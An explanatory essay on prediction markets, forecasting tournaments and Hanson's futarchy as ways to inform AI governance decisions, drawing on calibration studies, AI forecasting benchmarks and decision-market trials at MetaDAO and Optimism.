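# Can Prediction Markets and Forecasting Aggregate Value Judgments for AI Governance?

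## How markets and forecasting tournaments combine beliefs

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a later outcome, such as an election result or the passage of a law. Traders who misjudge the outcome lose money, so people read the prices as probabilities. A forecasting tournament serves a similar purpose without trading. Entrants state probabilities for events, and the organisers score their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

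People have proposed using these methods for public decisions for decades. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters define the goal and markets choose the policies. In 2007 a group that included Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could improve both public and private decisions. The magazine Asterisk (2026), which retells this history, reports that the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars in trades each month, although roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. Other proposals go further than Hanson's and would have markets or forecasters predict moral judgments, or even replace them. Whether that could work depends on what information a price or a pooled forecast contains.

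In December 2026, for example, the US Congress faced a decision about whether a government should require approval before a developer releases an advanced AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that prohibits release before approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator but no binding federal safety standards.

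People who disagree about an approval rule may disagree about facts, such as how often a released model would do serious harm, how long approval would take, or whether examiners would recognise a dangerous model. But two people can agree on all of that and still disagree about how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. That is a dispute over a value judgment, a claim about what is good, right, fair or worth what is given up for it.

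### From a contract to a probability

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if Congress enacts an approval requirement for advanced AI models before the end of 2027, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 26 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% values the contract at 40 cents, and so expects to gain 14 cents on each one bought. A trader who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 16 cents on each one sold. Only a trader who puts the chance at 26% expects to break even whether buying or selling. For this reason, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) treats a price as the market's consensus belief.

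Trading also moves the price. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a respected election analyst gives a party a 90% chance of winning while its contract costs 30 cents. Anyone who trusts the analyst has a reason to buy until the price reaches 90 cents, and each purchase pushes the price up. Mistakes that many people can see should therefore not last, as long as the profit from correcting them is worth the trouble.

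Someone also has to decide whether the event happened, a step known as resolution, which can be hard even when the question sounds simple. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, and that the people voting on the resolution switched sides several times over whether his jacket counted as one. A contract on AI approval would have to define "advanced model" and "approval" beforehand.

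Tournaments get their probabilities by asking for them, so they need a formula that rewards honest answers. The most common is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, give a worked case. A forecaster says 70%, which leaves 30% for the event not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Low scores are good: zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens. (Some organisations count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure.)

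A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% cuts the penalty to 0.02 if the event happens but raises it to 1.62 if it does not, for an expected penalty of 0.50. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports r adds 2(r − q)² to the expected penalty, which is zero only when r equals q.

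Scoring formulas that look just as sensible can fail to reward honesty. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting their true belief of 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Entrants would soon learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does.

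### What a price adds up

It is not obvious what sort of average of traders' differing beliefs a price of 26 cents represents, or whether it is an average at all. The economist Charles Manski raised this doubt in 2004. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of traders who have logarithmic utility. Such traders value equal percentage gains in wealth equally, so going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to them as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

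At price p, such a trader with wealth w and belief q buys w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts, and sells when that number is negative. The market clears when purchases match sales, so the w(q − p) terms must sum to zero across traders. Solving for p gives the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose a market has two traders. One has $900 and gives the approval law a 20% chance, and the other has $100 and gives it 80%. The price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, while the unweighted average is 50%. At 26 cents, the poorer trader wants to buy about 281 contracts for $73, and the richer one wants to sell the same number.

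*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) offers the best justification for giving richer traders more weight. Kelly bettors stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth, which is equivalent to maximising expected logarithmic utility. After each question resolves, money moves toward whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability. Suppose the two traders again hold 80% and 20% on a second question. If Congress passes the law, the $100 trader ends up with about $308, and the price on the second question would be 38%. If Congress does not pass it, that trader has $27 left, and the price would be 22%.

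Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that these transfers match Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, if one treats each trader's share of the wealth as the prior probability that the trader is right. They also proved that, under logarithmic scoring, the price's total error over any run of questions exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. If that trader started with a tenth of the wealth, the limit is about 2.3, however long the run.

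This defence assumes that traders have been through many rounds of betting. Someone who made a fortune selling chips can bet it on the first question without any forecasting record. A forecaster can also profit while being less accurate than the market, as Gu and colleagues show. In their example, the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the price, but buying a contract still earns 10 cents on average because the contract is underpriced. Conversely, on leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades, every AI agent lost money, including several that had forecast more accurately than the market.

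The averaging result also depends on traders' attitudes to risk. Manski considered risk-neutral traders, who stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, the same money lets a trader buy twice as many contracts as it lets them sell, so the market clears only if there are two sellers for every buyer. The price is then the 67th percentile of beliefs, not the mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as an extreme case. They found that when traders are more typically cautious and their beliefs are moderately spread, the price is usually within a percentage point of the mean.

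Traders' preferences about an outcome do not enter the market price. Each trader's order depends on wealth, belief and price, and a contract on a bill passing pays the same dollar to supporters and opponents. A supporter who expects the bill to fail does best by selling. Pollsters have to ask for expectations explicitly, as Gallup did before the 2004 US presidential election when it told people to name the likely winner "regardless of whom you support". About 62% of respondents in such polls thought George W. Bush the likelier winner, while the contract on Bush stood at 55 cents. The two numbers are compatible because the polls measured the share of people who gave Bush a better than 50% chance, while the price approximated the average probability people gave him.

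What traders want can still affect prices in two ways. First, the model assumes that traders have no other stake in the event. An AI developer that would lose money under an approval law might buy the contract as insurance, and pay more than the probability it assigns to the law passing would justify. Second, some people bet on the outcome they want, and the price then stays accurate only if enough profit-seekers take the other side, which does not always happen. Astral Codex Ten describes a persistent conservative lean on PredictIt, an exchange that capped bets at $850 when correcting the lean would have taken something like $85,000. In both cases, traders' wishes introduce an error into the probability and do not make the price a fair count of what people want.

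Voting and willingness to pay, unlike the market price, measure what people want. Suppose the $900 trader favours the approval law and would pay $50 to have it, while the $100 trader opposes it and would pay $20 to stop it. A vote between them would be a tie. Adding up willingness to pay favours the law by $30, though the richer person can have more influence, as in the market. The contract on whether Congress will pass the law would stay at 26 cents even if the two swapped opinions on the law's merits, provided they kept their beliefs about its chances.

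### Three kinds of question

Some questions about AI approval concern what will happen, such as whether a model released without government approval will contribute to a cyberattack that costs more than $10 billion before 2029. The answer may be hard to establish, but it is a matter of fact, so a contract can pay out based on it. Contracts can also cover a policy's results, such as whether an attack of that size will happen if Congress requires approval. These contracts need a conditional market, which refunds all trades if the condition isn't met.

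Other questions are about what a group will judge to be right. One example is whether most members of a randomly chosen citizens' panel will say, after a week of hearings, that the government should require approval. The subject is moral, but traders can forecast the panel's vote as they would any other event. A trader who is sure that the panel will get it wrong should still bet on the answer it is likely to give.

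Congress, however, has to decide whether the government should require approval. No future event will settle that question, so an exchange would have no basis for deciding whom to pay. The exchange could pay according to the panel's vote, but the contract's price would then be a forecast of that vote. A price of 80 cents would mean that traders think the panel will probably say yes. If the panel is wise, its likely verdict is useful evidence about what to do, but someone has to argue separately that it is wise, because the contract doesn't pay traders for being right about that.

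### The accuracy record in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy is the main reason to consult either method, and the most basic test of a price's accuracy is calibration. About 75% of contracts that trade at 75 cents should pay out. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) tested this on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. Sports prices in the last two days before a result were close to correct. On Kalshi, however, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly all time horizons, and this pattern held on both exchanges. In most fields, prices were compressed further toward 50% the longer a contract had left to run.

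Contracts on unlikely outcomes can be overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero, and the loss became a gain of 4.1 cents when the researchers grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight. They did not find the bias in sports.

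More money in prediction markets has not reliably led to better accuracy. Asterisk's analysis covered 6,797 markets from 2024 to early 2026 on subjects that its author judged potentially useful, such as conflicts, tariffs and recessions. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but not since. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample.

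Asking people directly does about as well as making them trade, if one combines the answers carefully. In an older study that offers the cleanest comparison, Dana and colleagues used 113 geopolitical questions from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, and had traders in a prediction market state a probability with each order. Market prices earned a Brier score of 0.227. A simple average of the stated probabilities did worse, at 0.283. The researchers then kept only the most recent fifth of the answers, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result away from 50%, because each person's estimate leaves out what the others know. Their formula turns an average of 70% into about 84%. These changes lowered the score to 0.210, though the advantage over prices was not statistically significant. Averaging prices with the processed answers did significantly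 better than prices alone, so the traders evidently had information that prices did not fully reflect.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark draws some questions from forecasting platforms and generates others from databases of things like stock prices and conflict deaths. In spring 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead on the platform questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put their Brier score at roughly 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI, where lower is better and a 50% guess scores 0.25. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable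 from superforecasters overall, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on the platform questions.

The human baseline in that comparison is weak because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate statistically to newer questions. Superforecasters surveyed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also pointed out that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the old baseline among its own caveats.

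A contest with fresh human forecasts points the same way. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. (De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

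How much skill can improve forecasts depends on the subject. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets on sports improve on a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13.

Prediction markets handle distant events poorly, partly because traders can earn more elsewhere. If stocks return 5% a year on average, nobody gains by tying up money for a year to correct a 4% error in a contract, and the problem is far worse for a question about AI in 2050. Markets also do poorly on neglected subjects. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets drew about $8,000 each, and one gave a 3% chance to a surge in German cases that arrived with the Omicron variant. Asterisk found only dozens of markets on AI progress, with $25 million in volume, and judged them too poor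 to guide a decision. Some pay out based on which model leads a public vote that week. The questions that matter most for AI policy, such as whether AI systems will be misaligned, tend not to be on the exchanges at all. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to their long horizons, their conditional form and the difficulty of resolving them.

The contract on the approval law has two of these weaknesses, because it is political and more than a year from its deadline. Le's estimates give a rough idea of the correction it might need. The adjustment for political contracts with more than a month to run turns a price of 26 cents into a probability of about 14%, leaving aside any general tilt toward yes or no.

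## Voting on the goal and betting on the policy

A member of Congress deciding how to vote on an approval law for AI models needs to know how the country would fare with the law and without it. A contract on whether the law will pass is little help with that. Futarchy would use markets to estimate how the country would fare in each case, and would choose the option with the better estimate.

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007; first version 2000, journal version 2013) describes a design in which elected representatives would define a formula for national welfare and oversee its measurement. Traders would bet on the country's score under each proposed policy. A policy would become law once prices clearly showed that traders expected it to raise the score.

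### What the proposal assumes

The plan assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not pool the information people already have, that speculative markets are the best general method known for pooling it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well or badly.

To support the claim about democracy, Hanson points to tariffs and immigration, where policy is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice, and to the large differences in growth among countries, including democracies. Hanson argues that governments would adopt a policy much less often if everyone knew it would hurt most voters. But a government may also fully understand a bad policy's effects and adopt it anyway to satisfy a powerful group. Hanson accepts that democracy's main failing might be something else, but replies that futarchy could still be worthwhile if it did not make that failing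 much worse.

A legislature could also simply listen to experts. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson objects that experts with official power might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the people who know most. A market does not need anyone to pick the experts, because people who bet without knowledge lose money and therefore influence. He cites evidence that Florida orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight, and that election markets beat national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. The claim that markets are the best method is harder to defend now, since Dana and colleagues got equally accurate probabilities by asking people directly and combining the answers well. But futarchy could use a well-run forecasting tournament instead of a market, since it might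 supply the same estimates.

Hanson makes only modest claims about welfare in his examples, such as that people in Sweden are on average more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia. Choosing between policies takes a much finer measure, since a single law rarely makes that much difference. Hanson answers that economists already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest they raise GDP. He argues that anyone who accepts such advice should also accept a market's estimate of a policy's effect on GDP, because traders can read the studies too and probably have a reason when they disagree with them.

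### A bet that may never count

Suppose Congress has adopted a welfare measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is considering the approval rule for advanced AI models. An exchange lists a contract that pays the score in dollars, so a score of 0.70 pays $0.70. The contract trades in two conditional markets. Trades in the first count only if the rule becomes law, and those in the second only if it does not. The price settles at $0.62 with the rule and $0.58 without it.

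One trader expects a score of 0.66 with the rule and buys 100 contracts in that market for $62. If the rule passes and the official score is later 0.70, the contracts pay $70, for a profit of $8. If the score is 0.55, the trader loses $7. If the rule does not pass, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the $62, whatever the country's score.

The refund lets the trader ignore cases where the rule fails. If q is the chance that the rule passes, and m is the score the trader expects if it does, the expected profit is 100 × q × (m − 0.62) dollars. Whether that is a gain or a loss depends only on m. The price therefore estimates what Hanson writes as E[W|N], the expected value of welfare, W, given the new policy, N. The price in the other market estimates E[W|Q], where Q is the status quo. Traders here expect the score to be 0.04 higher with the rule, though the rule may not be the cause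 of the difference.

The chance of passage does affect how much a trader can earn. With m at 0.66, the expected profit is $2 if the rule has an even chance of passing and 20 cents if it has one chance in twenty. Traders therefore have little reason to study a proposal that seems unlikely to pass, so a good proposal may remain unlikely to pass. Hanson suggests that supporters of such a proposal first persuade traders to approve a small local trial.

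Traders might also have to wait decades for the final score, and they could earn more by holding stocks during that time. Hanson would therefore settle bets in an asset that earns a competitive return, such as shares in a stock index fund. Our trader would pay 62 shares and get back 70, and would keep whatever the shares had earned in the meantime.

### What GDP+ would count

Hanson calls the welfare measure GDP+, to suggest an improved version of gross domestic product. The simplest formula takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages the results over the indefinite future, discounting later years by a few percent annually. Because of the square root, each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer. If GDP rises from 100 to 121, its square root rises from 10 to 11, but another increase of 21 raises it only to about 11.9.

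A slightly more complex version adds the square roots of the incomes of separate groups, which builds in a preference for equality. Two groups with incomes of 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20. Two groups with incomes of 144 and 64 also score 20, although their total income is 4% higher. Legislators who cared more about one group could give it a larger weight.

Representatives could add terms for lifespan, leisure, the environment, culture and happiness. They would also have to decide whose welfare counts. Hanson mentions foreigners and animals, and expects population change to be one of the hardest problems. As an illustration, he suggests a 10% weight for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants. For things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of a city centre, several independent commissions could each publish a ranking, and the formula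 would use the median.

All of this matters for the approval rule. If GDP+ counted only output, a cyberattack that killed a hundred people would count only through the work and property the country lost. The price gap of 0.04 would leave out the deaths themselves, and traders who cared about them would have no way to correct the omission by trading. The correction would have to come from a vote. Hanson imagines representatives improving the formula gradually, by comparing the choices it would recommend before and after each amendment. (A variant would have juries test proposed formulas on sample cases.)

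An average over the indefinite future also creates a practical problem, because officials would have to keep publishing scores under every old formula forever. Hanson suggests stopping after twenty years and letting the rest of the payment depend on welfare as the country officially defines it by then. Part of today's bet would therefore be about values that voters have not yet adopted.

### The full rule and its veto

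In its simple form, the rule of government is that a proposal becomes law as soon as an approved market clearly estimates that E[W|N] is greater than E[W|Q]. The difference must be clear so that a proposal doesn't pass because of an accident of trading. As an example, Hanson suggests that the gap between the two prices should average at least twice the bid-ask spreads (the distance between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will take) over each of two consecutive weeks. If the spread in each approval market were one cent, a lasting gap of four cents would be enough. Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, and would get back ten times that if it passed.

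Traders could also approve a different procedure for making decisions. For example, if the basic rule required a year of favourable prices, traders who expected faster decisions to raise welfare might adopt a regime that required only a week. The basic rule would still take precedence over the new regime and could be used to replace it.

The full rule adds a veto in case the formula has a mistake. Suppose the welfare measure counts output, health and attacks but omits the freedom to do independent research. The approval rule would drive small research groups out of the field, and representatives would object if they noticed. But they might take months to amend the formula, and by then the groups would have closed. Hanson's remedy is a second pair of markets, whose contracts pay according to welfare as the law will define it after a set delay, such as a year. A trader who spots the gap can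 bet that representatives will fill it. If those prices were 0.54 with the approval rule and 0.57 without it, the rule would fail, even though it leads by 0.04 under the current definition. The prices are available immediately, so the decision doesn't have to wait for the contracts to pay out.

The veto depends on traders in the second pair of markets, who have to predict both what the world will be like and what the legislature will have decided to value. If they expect lobbyists to get the term for cyberattacks removed, they will price the contracts as if it were already gone, even if they disapprove, and the veto could block a rule whose only purpose is to prevent attacks. The veto also doesn't protect against a mistake that representatives will not notice or will not fix within the year. Hanson accepts the further drawback that representatives with private knowledge of coming amendments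 would gain power.

Another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss, is that passing the rule might itself change which amendments the legislature makes to the formula. The two veto prices would then refer to different formulas, and a gap between them could come from that difference rather than from any change in how people live.

### Keeping the measure honest

A legislature could defeat the system by writing policies into the welfare formula. Suppose traders expect the approval rule to lower welfare from 0.58 to 0.55. If representatives add a term worth 0.10 whenever such a rule is in force, the price with the rule rises to 0.65 and the rule passes, even though the traders are still forecasting honestly. Hanson, who uses a road as his example, would have courts strike down such terms and hopes voters would treat them as a scandal. In the worst case, representatives would choose policies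 directly, much as they do now.

Courts would find the line hard to draw, because Hanson lets the measure count some actions as good or bad in themselves. Legislators who think selling an uninspected model is wrong in itself could count each sale against national welfare. If they object only because they expect inspections to prevent accidents, they should put accidents in the formula and let traders estimate how many the inspections would prevent. The same term could be valid or void depending on why legislators included it, which judges would have to determine.

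Markets could also corrupt the measure of welfare, because traders earn money from the official score and can profit as much from a policy that inflates it as from one that improves people's lives. If the approval rule let approved developers keep accident reports secret, recorded harm would fall, and Hanson acknowledges that traders would favour the policy for that reason. The full proposal therefore bars any policy that would substantially and systematically influence how the country defines or measures welfare. Several agencies could also measure welfare separately, with the median as the official score. If the definition of welfare were amended, the agencies would keep publishing scores under older definitions for as long as bets on them remained open.

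These protections would catch a clause about secret reports more easily than a slow drift toward whatever the statistics overstate. Hanson concedes that traders would favour policies that increase the measurement error as well as policies that increase real welfare. He replies that businesses face the same problem when they reward managers for measured results, and often handle it.

### MetaDAO bets on the price of a token

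Hanson wanted organisations to test the idea before any nation tried it. He imagines a company whose charter makes the chief executive's job depend on two markets in its stock, one conditional on the chief executive staying and the other on dismissal. If companies did well with such markets, a government agency might copy them, and later a country.

Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which use software on a blockchain to carry out their rules, have taken something like the corporate step. Holders of a tradable token usually make a DAO's decisions by majority vote. MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, uses decision markets instead. Its measure of success is the price of its own token, META.

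Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, describes the original procedure. Each proposal gets a pass market and a fail market in META, and both run for three days. The proposal passes if the average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher than in the fail market. The average weights the quiet first hours and the busy last hours equally.

Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* of MetaDAO's code describes how the software cancels bets. Suppose META costs $1,100 in the pass market. A trader who deposits $1,100 receives 1,100 "pass dollars" and 1,100 "fail dollars", and spends the pass dollars on one pass token. If the proposal passes, the pass token turns into a real META token and the fail dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass token becomes worthless and the fail dollars turn back into $1,100. The trader then gets the refund Hanson described without an exchange having to issue it.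 Hanson's paper mentions a similar arrangement, in which people trade conditional assets rather than conditional promises.

An important difference from Hanson's scheme is that nobody measures welfare afterwards. The winning traders hold a token they can sell at once for whatever other buyers will pay.

These markets have made consequential decisions. According to the disclosure filing that MetaDAO published through Blockworks, a crypto media and data company, the markets approved destroying 970,000 of the 990,000 tokens in the treasury in March 2024. They also approved several rounds of fundraising, up to $240,000 a month for the company that develops the software, and a grant of 0.1% of the token supply to Hanson for two years of advice. They have rejected other proposals, including one to build Futard.io, a site where people could launch joke currencies governed by futarchy.

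The clearest case is a sale that the market rejected in October 2025. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that two venture capital firms would have bought $6 million of new tokens at 30% to 40% below the market price, diluting existing holders by 7% to 8%. By simple arithmetic, that would have cost the holders about 2.5% of the value of their tokens, unless the firms' backing offset the loss. Traders exchanged about $878,800 on the proposal, which failed. Later that month, according to Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, the market approved a sale of up to 2 million tokens on condition that MetaDAO disclose each transaction within 24 hours. That sale raised $10 million.

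Other organisations have used MetaDAO's system for decisions about their own survival. In March 2026, holders of the token of Ranger Finance, a trading platform, proposed to liquidate its treasury. They accused the team of misrepresenting its business results before it raised money, according to SolanaFloor (2026). The proposal passed after three days of trading, and more than $5 million came out of the treasury and the trading pools. Supporters called this proof that decision markets protect investors, while critics cited by SolanaFloor said uninformed participants had produced an inefficient result. In June 2026, another market approved a buyout of holders of the ZKFG token. Solana Compass gives the closing prices as $0.1614 if the buyout passed and $0.1545 if it failed, a gap of about 4.5%, on $647,450 of trading.

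Participation has been uneven. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or about $219 per trade, across all of the platform's markets in the months after a new version launched in May 2024. Four decisions at Sanctum, another organisation on the platform, drew 1,648 participants, though some may have been hoping for free tokens. Pine Analytics reports that trading on proposals rose to $3.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, from $205,000 the quarter before, and that the number of organisations launched under MetaDAO's rules went from two to eight. But Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* puts MetaDAO's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $556,000, down almost 80%, although imitators have started to build similar systems on other blockchains.

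A small group of people from the development company can also overrule the markets. If at least three of them agree, they can upgrade the software and remove or cancel proposals. MetaDAO says it plans to give up these powers eventually.

These figures don't show whether the decisions were good. A rejected proposal leaves no result to compare with its price, and a token's price after an approved one also reflects other events that week. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) compared token returns with Bitcoin's over the 11 days around the end of voting, for 1,806 proposals at 35 DAOs. After adjusting for how the same tokens did at other times, the average difference was −1.7%, but this estimate was not robust enough to attribute to the decisions. Traders may also have guessed the voting results in advance, in which case prices would already have moved. It is therefore hard to check a decision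 market against actual outcomes, even when the goal is a number anyone can look up.

### Optimism bets on deposits

Optimism, a group that governs a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, ran an experiment in 2025 that allowed forecasts to be compared with results. It offered grants of 100,000 of its OP tokens to projects that might attract deposits. Forecasters chose five of 22 candidates through a market, and the Grants Council, which normally awards such grants, chose five from the same list. Optimism measured the increase over 84 days in each project's "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets that users had deposited in it.

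The design borrowed only part of futarchy. Optimism, which consulted Hanson, gave participants play money to buy UP tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low, or DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates won. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Almost nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

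Their forecasts were far too high. The estimates for the five winners totaled about $239 million, but a member of the Grants Council put the actual increase at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the top choice with a forecast of $59 million, gained nothing. It had apparently planned to attract deposits of its token into other projects, which did not count as deposits in Rocket Pool. The forecasts for the ten leading projects all fell between $37 million and $59 million, and Optimism suspects that the 50 million play tokens supplied at the start anchored them.

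The incentives probably made matters worse. Nobody could lose real money, and according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the prizes depended 75% on percentage profit and 25% on the amount of profit. A participant with a small stake could therefore do best by taking a big gamble. Optimism also recognised that people might have traded to steer the grants.

The forecasters' choice of projects looks better than their forecasts, since an error that inflated every estimate equally would not have changed which projects they chose. Deposits in their five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. But the two lists shared two projects, so the difference came from the other three on each list, and mostly from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters picked the two best performers,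 but also the worst of the projects either side chose.

The council disputes the comparison. One member wrote that it had to rank names on a spreadsheet without knowing what the projects would do with the money, and left some of its votes blank. According to a comment in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the exercise also put the council in the role of a trader, whereas its real work is to evaluate plans. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications in its usual way. Whichever side is right, a comparison of three projects with three is too small to be reliable.

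A deeper problem was that the question asked forecasters only how much deposits would grow if a project received a grant, not how much they would grow without one. Hanson's rule needs both estimates. Without the second, a project that was already growing fast would score well even if the grant added nothing, and it could beat a small project that the grant would have helped a great deal.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* includes a follow-up that fits this explanation. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so the analysts could treat grants near the cutoff as if they had been assigned by chance. Deposits seemed to grow more in projects that received grants. After the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With five funded projects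 and 17 others, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why a token price is an easier goal than public welfare

MetaDAO and Optimism both started from a goal that participants largely shared. Strnad (2025) argues in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that for what he calls economic DAOs, the right answer is arguably whatever maximises the token's price. Holders may disagree about politics or about how much members should take part in decisions, but these can also affect the price, and every holder gains when it rises. Holders who dislike the direction can sell. Optimism had agreed on growth in deposits as the season's goal before the markets opened.

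Citizens have no such common interest in an approval rule for AI. Delays would hurt developers, patients might wait longer for a useful medical model, and the people spared a cyberattack would never know they had been spared. Adding up these effects requires deciding how much each one counts, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the rule.

A token's price is also easier to measure than deposits or GDP+. It is available every second and already reflects what buyers expect in later years, so MetaDAO can settle its bets after three days. Optimism took 84 days to measure deposits, and Rocket Pool showed that deposits also need a more careful definition. Even then, rising cryptocurrency prices can increase the dollar value of deposits when nobody deposits more. GDP+ would need public agencies, decades of data and protection from people with a reason to tamper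 with it.

The size of a decision's effect also matters. Selling 7% of a company at a discount visibly affects the value of its shares, while most laws have no detectable effect on national welfare. Token markets have this problem too, and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* notes that traders would not expect a change of mascot to move the price. Hanson's solution is to have markets approve a general policy for making a type of decision, such as where to build stadiums. That policy would then use a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or the stadium's profits. An AI regulator could do the same with a measure that covered only accidents, attacks and delays, but someone would still have to decide how many days of delay are worth one avoided attack.

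For a trial on a scale between companies and nations, Hanson chose monetary policy, because specialists there mostly agree on which statistics define success. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to improve those statistics. A central bank might measure success as total growth over ten years, minus unemployment, inflation and abrupt changes in any of the three, and use markets to choose each week whether to raise, lower or hold interest rates.

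A narrow goal is easy partly because it leaves out other people's interests. Holders of META do not have to consider people who own none. If an AI company used its share price to decide whether to release a model, harm to outsiders would count only as far as traders expected it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The company would approve a release that raised its share price by 5% even if it put a thousand strangers at risk.

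## Whether values can be separated from beliefs

A welfare measure for a whole country would have to count those thousand strangers, and under futarchy, representatives decide how much weight to give them. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to change how democracy handles information but not how it handles values.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who works with Hanson at George Mason University, wrote in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007), "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." He thinks Hanson relies too much on the distinction between facts and values, and on the idea that people can state facts independently of the frameworks they use to understand them.

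Cowen also values democracy less for finding good policies than for letting citizens express themselves and maintaining their morale and cohesion. Hanson grants that people often vote to show what they care about, but sees no reason why this would do more harm if they voted only on values. His reply addresses self-expression better than cohesion, which may depend on citizens feeling that they chose the policy too. Cowen also told a newspaper that bad government is too complex a problem for predictions to solve. Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that elections, courts and constitutions are also far simpler than the problems they handle. That is a fair answer to the complaint about complexity, but it doesn't address the point about values and beliefs.

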